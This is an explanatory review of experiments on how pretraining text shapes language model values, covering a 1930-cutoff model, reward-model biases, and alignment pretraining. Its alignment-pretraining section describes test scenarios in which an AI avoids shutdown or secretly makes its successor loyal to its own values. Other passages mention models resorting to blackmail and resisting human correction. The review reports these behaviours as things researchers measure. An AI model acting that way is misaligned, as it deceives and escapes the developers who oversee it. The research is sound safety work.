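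An experiment testing the claim that markets favour winning over caring has to separate the effects of training text from those of reward. To test the text, developers could compare the effects of training on ordinary commercial writing and on essays about human selfishness of the same length and quality, since the studies of traders and of economics students suggest that these could have opposite effects. To test the reward, they could score a model on whether simulated customers come back. If the model still learned to cheat customers who were able to notice, that would be strong evidence for the claim. If the cheating disappeared, the problem would be scoring each sale separately.

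Researchers are unlikely to use a capable language model to test the claim about a system trained only on markets, because market text is too narrow to produce one. They could instead increase the share of market text in the training data, or the weight of the commercial reward, and see whether the model becomes more willing to harm people when no rule would prevent the harm and no customer would notice it. If the model competed harder but stayed honest, that would be evidence against the inference that a competitive system will also be ruthless.

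Testing the claim that wider experience supplies the missing values would require comparing models trained on corpora of equal size and quality that differ in breadth, and separately comparing models trained on broad text with models trained on well-chosen text. Good manners in ordinary conversation would be weak evidence, since developers train for them directly. Yudkowsky and Soares want to see how models behave in strange, high-pressure situations, which is also where Sornette and colleagues would expect coercion to appear. If a broadly trained model resorted to blackmail in such situations as readily as a narrowly trained one, that would be evidence against the claim. If it did not resort to blackmail, that would answer much of Sornette and colleagues' case but would persuade Yudkowsky and Soares less, because they worry mainly about systems more capable than any that researchers can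 yet test.

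## Models trained on different bodies of text: a 1930 model and two families of reward models

The most direct way to find out whether values come from text is to compare models that learned from different text. Few models are suitable, because nearly all current ones learned from the web, either directly or through text from other web-trained models. One exception is a model whose training text stops at the end of 1930. In a second comparison, between models from different companies, researchers could follow a difference in values from pretraining into post-training.

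### Talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They stopped at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works published up to then. Talkie's answers reflect these sources. In conversations that The Decoder, an AI news site, reported in 2026, Talkie predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days and that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away".

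The team also trained a modern twin on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, but its lead shrank by about half when the team removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy, but these tests all measured ability rather than values.

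Even so, the two models' training texts differ in more than age. Talkie's entire corpus comes from paper documents, and the programs that turn scans into text make many mistakes. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on the output of such programs reached only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70 per cent. The genres also differ, since patents and law reports are unlike web forum posts.

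Some later text also got past the team's filter, so Talkie has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured the extent of this problem by asking several historical models about 1,744 events. Talkie's chat version gave the right year and correct details for 34.5 per cent of the events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 events after it. On a looser standard that ignored the year, it was correct on 0.9 per cent of the later events.

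That is reassuring about facts but less so about values. Luo and colleagues trained their own historical model, TypewriterLM, and found that it had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the leak to a publication that the library had dated by the year its series began. Asking about the Act easily exposes such a leak, but a page of modern opinion about race or marriage could shift a model's answers without adding any facts that researchers could test for.

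### Where 25 models fall on a map of values

The World Values Survey, which Pourdavood put to Claude, also provides a well-known map of countries. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival, meaning an emphasis on basic security, to self-expression. The usual version places countries by their answers to ten questions. A country sits nearer the traditional end if its people say God is important in their lives, take pride in their nation and want more respect for authority, among other things. It sits nearer the self-expression end if they tolerate homosexuality, trust other people and are willing to sign petitions.

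In 2026 *The Economist* gave the survey to 25 leading models and placed them on this map, in a chart titled "Godless hippies". According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, nearly all of them were secular and progressive, some more so than Sweden. Talkie was the one notable exception. Its answers were much more conservative, though less traditional than the prevailing values in some Latin American and African countries.

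Talkie's position suggests that its answers give more weight to religion, patriotism and order taken together. But each position combines several answers, so a model could reach the same position with strong answers about God and quite ordinary ones about the nation.

A developer's home country seems to matter less to a model's values than one might think. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) used the World Values Survey and a moral foundations questionnaire to compare ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries. It concluded that American values persist in the Chinese models. Mediafax likewise notes that many Chinese models give progressive answers on same-sex marriage and gun control, even though they avoid subjects such as Taiwan. Training on shared web text would explain this, as would training new models on the output of older ones.

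Models from one company can still be far apart on the map. Tunguz, an investor who discussed the map on his blog, found that two models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, R1 and V4 Flash, were far from each other, while R1 was very close to OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek's models probably share much of their pretraining text, so either post-training moved them apart or survey answers are unstable. In either case, a large distance on the map, including Talkie's, doesn't imply a large difference in pretraining text.

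### Other reasons for Talkie's answers

A base model doesn't answer surveys reliably, so Talkie's chat version is the natural one to question, though its post-training was unusual. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on questions and answers extracted from old reference works, including cookbooks, encyclopedias, letter-writing guides and etiquette manuals such as *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859). They then applied direct preference optimisation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, which raised Talkie's average score for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned Talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

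These steps probably influence the assistant in opposite directions. A book on manners teaches deference and propriety, so it could make the assistant more traditional than the rest of the corpus would. A modern judge might give higher grades to answers that sound like a modern assistant, even when its task is only to grade how well they follow instructions. The developers admit some influence of this kind. An earlier, smaller Talkie answered in lists after this training, like a web article. Nobody can tell from the finished assistant which influence was stronger.

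To keep modern language out of their own model's answers, Luo and colleagues accepted an example answer only if all its words occurred in the historical passage it was based on, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A Claude model still wrote many of the questions, but it could not word the answers freely. This method is stricter than Talkie's, and the resulting assistant was also much worse at recalling history.

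Another possible explanation is that Talkie is a weak model. If a survey asks how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10 and most modern models answer 9, a model that picks numbers at random because it doesn't understand the question will average 5.5 and look conservative. Since the other models on the map cluster towards one corner, confusion alone would move a model away from them, towards traditional values.

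*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that Talkie's answers reflect more than confusion. The researchers turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. Talkie and GPT-5.5 each completed the sentences with a judgement and a reason. The researchers drew 25 completions for every sentence and used the most common verdict. The two models gave opposite verdicts on 10 of the 12 topics. For example, Talkie called the death penalty for murder justifiable and predicted that marriages between people of different races would fail. If Talkie's verdicts had been coin flips, the chance of it opposing GPT-5.5 on ten or more topics would have been about 2 per cent.

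The figure of 10 out of 12 still exaggerates how different the two models are in general. The researchers sought out contested moral questions, including some from a list of those on which American opinion had changed most. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a position in 94 of 300 early attempts, so the researchers restricted it to two options.

There is fairly good evidence that Talkie differs from modern models, but only weak evidence that it reflects public opinion in 1930. Eight of the topics came from Gallup polls taken between the mid-1930s and 1969, and Talkie's answers matched the majority view at the time on five. Coin flips would match at least five about 36 per cent of the time. The polls were also taken after Talkie's training text was written, in some cases decades after, so a mismatch could mean that public opinion had changed.

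Yakura and colleagues studied how Talkie affects people by having 240 participants in Britain and the United States predict and discuss the judgements of either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Before and after the session, participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale after a session with Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 after one with GPT-5.5. Participants often asked Talkie about women, race and homosexuality, and many pointed out that it endorsed equality in general while denying it to particular groups. These results bear on the hope that human experience teaches care. Talkie's corpus is a record of human experience by any reasonable standard, but the model seems to have learned a concern for others that excludes many people.

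A better-controlled experiment would compare Talkie with its modern twin. The project offers the twin for such comparisons on talkie-lm, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but only as a base model. Researchers could give both base models identical post-training, or skip post-training and measure the probability that each assigns to different answers. Yakura and colleagues also suggest a series of models with successively later cutoffs. A team of economic historians has already trained such a family, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. If its members shared a training recipe and their values changed steadily with the cutoff, differences in size or post-training could not explain the change.

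### Freedom or love

Probabilities from base models are quite informative about values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used them in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* to explain an odd difference between reward models. Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model, changing it to produce a score instead of text, and then training it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

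The researchers tested ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked many possible one-word answers by the score each reward model gave them. An earlier study by the same group had scored every token in a model's vocabulary this way. One developer had trained both a Gemma and a Llama reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its top scores to forms of "Love", and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

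Christian and colleagues also compared two categories of words from a dictionary compiled by psychologists. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as success, skill and freedom, and communion covers relationships, with words such as love, friends and family. Across 27 wordings of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the team asked for the worst thing ever, also in 27 wordings. This check is useful because a model that gave "love" a high score whatever the question would also rank it highly as the worst thing.

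The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which counts as a medium effect. If the rankings follow bell curves, a random ranking from the Llama family would favour agency more than one from the Gemma family about 61 per cent of the time, so the families overlap a lot. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

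Wanting freedom or being good at something harms nobody, and even the Llama-based models had more words about relationships than about achievement at the top, so it would be wrong to call one family caring and the other ruthless. A second dictionary, of moral concerns, measures care more directly. Gemma-based models ranked its care words higher as the best thing and lower as the worst. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, one family ranked the words higher as both the best and the worst thing, so those results may reflect vocabulary more than values.

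### Tracing the preference to pretraining

The language models underlying the reward models showed the same split. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that a small Llama and a small Gemma model gave to 82 nouns from the first dictionary. The split appeared in both the assistant versions and the base models, so its cause was already present before post-training.

The researchers then used the mathematics of reinforcement learning in reverse. Since the new probability of an output is proportional to old probability × exp(reward / β), anyone who knows both probabilities can work out the reward that would have led from one to the other:

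reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant.

If Gemma is the old model and Llama the new one, the formula gives the reward that would turn Gemma's answers into Llama's. But it also gives large values to tokens that both models would almost never produce. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, for example, gets a log ratio of 6.9. The team therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. This reduces that token's score to about 0.000003, while a word that goes from 20 to 60 per cent scores 0.44.

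Excluding formatting symbols, the word Llama favoured most over Gemma by this measure was "Freedom", and the word Gemma favoured most over Llama was "Love". "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models with 1 to 70 billion weights and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion. The gap also tended to widen with model size. If general human experience pulled models towards the same values, the larger and more capable models should be closer together.

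The study can't identify the documents responsible, because the two companies haven't published their full corpora and the families differ in architecture, tokenisation and training procedure as well as in text. It also examined only very short answers. The earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones, but a preference for the word "love" doesn't show that a model will act lovingly.

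### How much preference data it takes to change a model

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, with identical data and settings. When trained on about 77,000 preference pairs, the Gemma version gave higher scores to words such as "choice", and the Llama version to words such as "families". This gap was widest at the start and then narrowed. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, before the models had seen every pair once, and the rest of the training didn't close it.

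Training on more data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma. The team tested subsets of a second collection, from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, and found that it took about 100,000 pairs or more to overcome most of the difference. The source of the data mattered little. That amount was not enough for a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma and remained different from both. Another group's reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That group had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values.

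A likely reason for this persistence is that preference data covers only some of the choices a model can face. Training adjusts the difference in score between two answers that somebody has compared. If hardly any pairs compare an answer about freedom with one about friendship, training has little direct effect on how the model ranks them, and the base model's ranking remains. This explanation is more plausible because Obi and colleagues' audit found very few conversations about some values in widely used preference data.

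Pretraining can therefore influence an assistant twice, first through the probabilities it starts with and then through the reward model used to train it. The stronger the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the more the assistant keeps that model's values and the less it takes on the reward model's. A company that trains a Llama assistant with a Gemma-based reward model may unintentionally pass on some of Gemma's preferences.

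### Who is missing from the text

Both comparisons support the claim that pretraining shapes values. They provide much less evidence about whether broader experience makes a model more caring, because none of these corpora is broad in the relevant sense.

Writing has existed for only a small part of human history, and for most of that time most people couldn't write. Talkie's corpus is narrower still, because it includes only text published in English. Farm labourers, servants, children and colonised peoples appear in it mainly as other people described them. For example, a novel from 1890 may describe a housemaid's day in great detail, but its author is unlikely to have been a housemaid.

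Yakura and colleagues add that the bias compounds. Somebody has to write a text and publish it, an archive has to keep it, a library has to scan it, and a program has to read the scan correctly. If a labourer's words are half as likely as a lawyer's to get through each of these five stages, they are 1/32 as likely to reach the model.

Luo and colleagues built the corpus for TypewriterLM from ten sources, but books from Harvard's library make up 97.7 per cent of the tokens, and most of the text dates from the nineteenth century. The proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, are among the few sources that record how ordinary people spoke, and they account for 0.07 per cent. Doubling the corpus with more books from the same library would reduce that share further. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, about four times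 what Talkie had. More text should make a better model, but if it is more of the same kind, the new model will represent the same society in more detail. Levine and colleagues seem aware of this, and name other languages as a priority partly for the range of perspectives they would add.

Web text comes from far more kinds of people than ever published a book, but almost all of it was written within the same few decades, and many languages barely appear in it. Talkie and its twin were thus both trained on narrow samples of human life. Testing whether breadth matters would require a third model with the same architecture, trained on 130 billion tokens from each corpus. If training on a wider range of human experience makes a model more caring, this model should show more concern than either of the others for the people each of them neglects. If its answers merely fell between theirs, the mixture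 would have averaged two sets of values without improving on them.

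## Pretraining on stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

Talkie and its modern twin learned from texts that differ in nearly every respect, so nobody can say which difference changed their values. A more precise experiment changes only one kind of text, and text about AI is an obvious choice. Developers tell an assistant that it is an AI, and if it takes its character from the corpus, as the persona account holds, it may act the way AIs in the corpus act. Many of those AIs are villains. The web has plenty of films about murderous computers and essays by safety researchers on how a machine might deceive its makers, and some researchers worry that this material helps bring about the behavior it warns against.

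Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this worry in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the text about AI. A full run cost roughly $35,000, which a small research group can afford, but models of this size are far behind the leading ones.

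### Four models that differ in text about AI

The team trained the first model on the ordinary text. For the second, they removed any document that contained a term associated with AI, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language model", or that contained both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a word suggesting harm, such as "kills" or "manipulates". This removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data and 7.9 per cent of the midtraining data, which the team replaced with repeats of the remaining text. To miss as few relevant documents as possible, they accepted many false positives, including a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on networking.

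The team trained the other two models on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents built around the test itself. Claude Opus 4.5 first wrote 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning that developers and users would reject it. The misaligned action is tempting because it would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by letting it avoid shutdown. In one question, the model has to design its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values.

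For 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and podcasts, other models then wrote news stories, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots about an AI facing a similar choice. For each question, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which the AI chooses badly and about as many in which it chooses well and gives its reasons for rejecting the alternative. The bad examples made up about 1 per cent of the third model's training tokens, and the good examples made up the same share of the fourth's. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

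The team also trained versions with the synthetic documents added only in an extra billion tokens at the end, using about a tenth as much synthetic text. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training, and after identical post-training with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Before, matched questions | Before, unmatched | After, matched questions | After, unmatched |
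|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Bad examples throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Bad examples at the end | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
| Good examples throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Good examples at the end | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Each question had two options, so a model with no preference would score 50 per cent. The ordinary model was not far from that before post-training, so web text seems to have left it undecided more than it made it bad. Filtering lowered the rate on both sets of questions, as expected if stories about badly behaved AI are self-fulfilling. But the ordinary model also had the strongest tendency to choose by position. Each question appeared in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50 per cent, and this tendency may explain part of the gap between 45 and 31 per cent.

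Adding examples of well-behaved AIs made a much larger difference than filtering did, and doing both was only slightly better than adding the examples alone. Tice and colleagues conclude that developers don't need to remove all pessimistic writing about AI if they add enough of these good examples. Bad examples had no effect on the unmatched questions when they were spread through training, but had a large effect when they came at the end.

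It is less clear how general these effects are. The unmatched questions had no documents of their own, but they cover the same dangers in the same format, and the same model wrote them. When the team tried looser material, it worked much worse. They had added a kindly AI companion to out-of-copyright fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn*, and had also written stories about a virtuous character in many periods and places. The researchers suggest that fiction spends most of its words on plot and scenery, or that going from everyday kindness to high-stakes decisions is too hard for a model of this size. Either way, this is a poor result for the hope that good stories in general make a good model. (The characters on trial were AIs, and writing about how people treat one another might have a different effect.)

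Results from standard personality questionnaires support the same conclusion. Traits such as agreeableness barely differed between the models, and post-training removed most of the differences in traits such as ruthlessness towards others. The models probably learned something quite specific from the good documents, namely that an AI doesn't deceive its developers or grab power even when it could. That is worth teaching, but it is very different from teaching a model to care about people.

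### Why the model with bad examples improved most

Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about two million conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation. The model with good examples still did better than the ordinary one, at 9 against 34 per cent, so post-training had not erased the effect of its early training. Surprisingly, the model with bad examples throughout was slightly worse than the ordinary model before post-training but clearly better afterwards, at 21 per cent.

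In the simple formula that reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation share, equal rewards multiply the odds of a behaviour by the same factor whatever its starting rate. Here the same post-training multiplied the odds of a misaligned choice by about 0.62 in the ordinary model, 0.26 in the model trained on bad examples throughout, and 0.27 in the model trained on them only at the end. That last model still made misaligned choices 43 per cent of the time after post-training because it had started at 74 per cent. These factors are rough, since the wording of the questions changed slightly after post-training and much of the post-training was imitation. Bad examples seem to have made a model easier to correct whenever they came, but late ones also led to a higher rate of misaligned choices before post-training.

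The difference may have more mundane explanations. The ordinary model's tendency to choose by position persisted after post-training, which would keep its rate closer to 50 per cent. The team could do only one run of each kind, so chance variation in the starting weights might also account for some of the difference. It is still unexplained why the rate for the model given bad examples throughout fell sharply early in midtraining, even though the proportion of bad examples stayed the same.

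The 9 per cent is similar to the rates for two ordinary models of about the same size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Given the same prompt, they chose the misaligned option 8 and 13 per cent of the time without having been trained on any of these documents, though both had more thorough training than the four experimental models. GPT-5.2, a leading model, chose it less than 1 per cent of the time, but 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A capable model can therefore easily tell what the questions are testing, so a low score is weak evidence of how it would behave over a long task with real tools.

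### Toxic text and easier correction

An earlier experiment supports the idea that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour before developers can train it away. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0 to 25 per cent of the total. The team had the models continue thousands of prompts and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the results from 0 to 100.

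Before any correction, the model trained with 10 per cent 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, with average toxicity of 49.5 against 41.4 on one set of prompts. After direct preference optimisation it was less toxic, at 27.5 against 38.9. With 20 per cent 4chan data the figure was 29.3, so beyond a certain point adding more 4chan data stopped helping. Supervised fine-tuning reduced toxicity less, to 37.6 for the 10 per cent model and 39.3 for the clean one.

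Li and colleagues explain this by the way networks store concepts. A concept corresponds roughly to a direction among a network's internal values, and a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. If v_i is the direction of concept i, scaled to length one, the team defines its entanglement as

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j.

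An overlap of 0 means a concept has its own direction, and 1 means it shares its direction completely. With 12 concepts in four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. In a toy network of this kind, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as its share of the data grew. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, pushing a model away from it also pushes the model away from whatever shares its direction. Developers can suppress toxicity without much other damage if it is common enough to have its own direction.

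Results from the larger models fit this account. Simple classifiers using only internal values were, on average, about one percentage point better at detecting toxic text with the 25 per cent 4chan model than with the clean one. The team also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal values along the relevant direction while it writes. Weak steering brought the 10 per cent 4chan model down to 16.3 and the clean model only to 36.3, with hardly any loss of fluency in either.

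This is fairly good evidence for keeping the ugly parts of the human record in a corpus, as Sornette and colleagues recommend. But the benefit appeared only after somebody trained or steered the model against toxicity. A broad corpus also contains unkindness that no developer thinks to correct, such as the condescension towards servants in a Victorian novel. The first half of the result applies there, so more exposure means more of the behaviour.

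### Comments on the text from the first token

Aydin and colleagues proposed keeping such material and having a narrator reflect on it. Minder and colleagues, including Aydin, have tested a version of this idea. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as dignity, honesty and power, and had a model write short first-person comments on about 51 million documents, a tenth of the corpus. Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful, and the rest came from a random sample of harmless ones. Each comment discussed the preceding passage in light of the constitution and cited relevant articles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up only about half a per cent of the training text. The team also prevented the rest of a document from drawing on the comment during training, so the original text remained intact as training material.

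The researchers compared models trained with comments from the start, with comments only in the last stage of pretraining, and with no comments. All of the models then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with answers in the same reflective first-person style. In the main experiment, the models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens.

One test had 678 scenarios with four possible actions, only one of which followed the constitution. The model trained with comments from the start chose that action 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.2 per cent for the model without comments and 25 per cent for random guessing. A second test used moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, such as the one about the fabricated drug-trial results. The model with early comments took the risky option less often by 18.2 percentage points, while adding comments only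 at the end brought no such improvement. Early comments also changed the model's priorities when two values conflicted, putting truthfulness and justice first, whereas the other models put learning and creativity first.

These results complicate the claim that early text shapes values by itself. Just before post-training, the gap was only 2.8 points on each test, and most of the difference appeared during post-training. That difference also depended on the style of the post-training answers. When the researchers kept the answers from the original datasets, the comments helped little on the dilemmas. Pretraining seems to have prepared a character that post-training could select, much as Marks and colleagues describe. As a check, the team removed every post-training example that cited a particular article. The model with early comments still cited that article about a fifth as often as before,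 and the model without comments never did.

In smaller models, with 1.7 billion weights and a fifth as much training text, the advantage on the dilemmas was only 2.2 points. Minder and colleagues take the growth from 2.2 to 18.2 points as a sign that larger models will benefit more. They may be right, but two sizes with one run each are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. The method is also meant to make models safer, but the advantage was reversed for one kind of risk. The model without comments was the least likely to resist correction by humans.

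One variant, which the team tried only at the smaller size, is the most relevant to the argument about breadth. They kept the comments but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents. Its score on the constitution test then fell to about the level of a model without comments. Apparently the comments helped only when the model also learned the text they were about, which is consistent with the 4chan result. However, the scores at this size were close to guessing, and most of the "harmful" documents were harmless. When a stronger model checked 975 documents with the worst possible rating, it classified 61 per cent as benign. Because most of the flagged documents were harmless, the poor performance of a fifth model trained without them is weak evidence about the effect of removing real cruelty.

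Further training weakened these values. After training on 60,000 examples from a chemistry course, all the models did worse on both tests, but those with early comments were still ahead. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry material mostly restored the scores. Resistance to jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, weakened much more. On one set of plainly harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent.

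The best time to start adding such documents may depend on what a developer wants to protect. *Alignment Pretraining* found that adding them late worked nearly as well as adding them early, perhaps because they resembled the test questions so closely that a model could learn the answers quickly. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), the models that were most robust when generating answers in the usual way had trained first on general safe text and were given the safety material only after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. This result favours starting early, though not necessarily from the first token.

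### Compassion for animals

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the original hope of a model that cares about others. Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose animals as the subject partly because developers rarely train for it, so other training would be less likely to interfere. They took Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that had already had post-training, and trained it further on about 2,500 synthetic documents in the style of institutional reports. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

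Each copy answered 26 open questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and invented species, and another model judged whether the answers showed, for instance, more concern for severe harm than for minor harm. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8 per cent, and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40.4 per cent. The comparison is uneven because the first copy was trained on 5.1 million tokens about compassion and the second on only 190,000. Nobody has yet checked the judging model's scores against those of human experts.

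The lead disappeared during training on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 per cent, and after 5,000 they were 52.2 and 51.7, which is no real difference. The second copy's score rose by 11 points during this training, so the test must partly measure how fully a model answers questions, as well as how much weight it gives to animals.

A side result is more encouraging for the idea that care is general. The animal documents never mentioned humans, yet models trained on them showed more compassion towards humans than models trained on documents about urban density, and this difference remained after further instruction training. The result calls for some caution because the test of compassion towards humans had only 15 questions and the researchers did not correct for making many comparisons.

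The lesson of these documents is also open to interpretation. They avoided moral appeals and presented concern for animals as a trait of competent institutions that increases efficiency and innovation. A model could learn from this that compassion is part of good work, or merely that compassion brings practical benefits. These lessons would lead to different behavior when compassion requires a sacrifice.

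### Why some values lasted and others faded

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the effect survived two million post-training conversations and then nearly two million more programming exercises and multiple-choice questions. The animal study's advantage disappeared after 5,000 conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains the difference, since they added documents to a finished assistant and the other team added them before the model became an assistant. The quantity of text may matter as much, because even the late version in *Alignment Pretraining* used about a hundred times as many synthetic tokens as the animal study. The tests also differ, and a model's choice between two fixed options can stay the same while the way it writes about animals changes completely.

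Ordinary further training is a mild threat to what the documents taught because it doesn't reward the opposite behavior. But fine-tuning on dangerous medical or financial advice made all four models in *Alignment Pretraining* misbehave in unrelated conversations, and the documents about well-behaved AI gave no protection. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), 45,000 tokens of fine-tuning with a competing motive overrode 190 million tokens of midtraining.

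Developers who use the method on large models combine it with other training that encourages the same behaviour. Anthropic trains Claude on synthetic documents in line with its constitution, then on model answers to difficult questions and in varied reinforcement-learning environments. It reports that each of the three lowers the rate of misaligned behaviour in situations unlike those in training. With this combination, the documents' effect doesn't have to survive later training without reinforcement.

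## Training on documents that describe people as helpful, self-interested or exploitative

Most of the documents in these experiments described how AIs behave, but an ordinary corpus contains far more about how people behave. If Frank and colleagues are right that people who expect defection defect themselves, cynical descriptions of people might make a language model less cooperative, even if nothing in the text describes how an AI should act. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested this in *Social Priors* by training copies of one model on different accounts of why people use AI assistants. They also distinguished pursuing one's own interests from exploiting others, two things that critics of commercial text tend to conflate.

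### Four accounts of the same users

The team started with 1,625 scenarios, each combining a field, a kind of user and a task, compiled from usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. For each scenario, another model wrote several sets of four documents, such as news articles, policy briefs and forum threads. The documents in a set shared an outline, names and an approximate length, but differed in the motive they attributed to AI users in general and to the person in the example.

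In one newspaper article, a product manager uses an assistant to draft a strategy document, and the manager's motive differs between versions. In the helping version, the manager wants to make a product accessible to people with severe motor impairments. In the self-advancement version, the manager wants to gain standing in the firm and get the plan adopted. In the task-completion version, the manager just has a milestone to meet. In the exploitation version, the manager is misrepresenting the project to win a bigger budget and leave the engineers with impossible deadlines.

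Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on about 11 million words of each kind of document, with three training runs per kind. Each resulting model is named here after its training documents, so the exploitation model is the one trained on documents about exploitative users. They repeated the work on another model, OLMo 3.1. The results below are for Qwen unless stated otherwise.

Training led the models to believe the documents they were trained on, as far as questions can measure belief. The model trained on documents describing people as exploitative agreed with their claims about users 98 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the original model. Its average agreement with statements that people in general can be trusted fell from 4.0 to 1.7 on a five-point scale, although the documents were only about people who use AI.

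### Self-interest without suspicion

The self-advancement documents are the closest in the study to ordinary commercial text, and their effect was very different from that of the exploitation documents. Kumar and colleagues gave the models 300 tasks, each worded with a harmless purpose, with a malicious one, and in a dual-use form that could serve either. The exploitation model attributed bad intent to 78 per cent of the harmless requests and 99 per cent of the dual-use ones. The other models, including the self-advancement model, did so for at most 2 per cent and 23 per cent respectively.

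The self-advancement model also responded to evidence about individual users. In one version of the test, each request followed five earlier ones from the same fictional person, which were either considerate or exploitative. In the considerate history, for example, a college instructor asked for a lesson outline with extra explanations for less prepared students. In the exploitative history, the instructor asked for an outline that would give the class an edge over neighbouring ones. For dual-use requests, an exploitative history raised the self-advancement model's rate of suspicion by 26 percentage points compared with a considerate one. The rise was similar for the helping and task-completion models, but only 9 points for the original. The exploitation model's judgement did not change at all. It had little room to become more suspicious, but a considerate history could have made it less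 so.

A test with 300 requests for personal advice gave a similar result. Before replying, each model described the user's apparent intent. When one person asked whether it would be wrong not to help a husband negotiate over a car repair, the exploitation model described this as a use of "emotional leverage". Words related to manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining advantage over others appeared in 36 per cent of that model's descriptions, and in no more than 8 per cent of any other model's.

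The self-advancement documents had some wider effects, most clearly in OLMo. The original OLMo favoured the answer that AI companies are oriented towards benefiting the public. After training on documents about self-advancing users, it favoured the answer that they pursue their own commercial position by legitimate means. It likewise favoured the answer that safety training mainly protects the developer from liability and reputational damage. Its confidence that people asking for advice want an objective answer also fell, to about 0.5, compared with 0.68 for the original and 0.17 for the exploitation version. The model had apparently learned that people and companies look after their own interests, and perhaps to be a little cynical about them, but not that they cheat.

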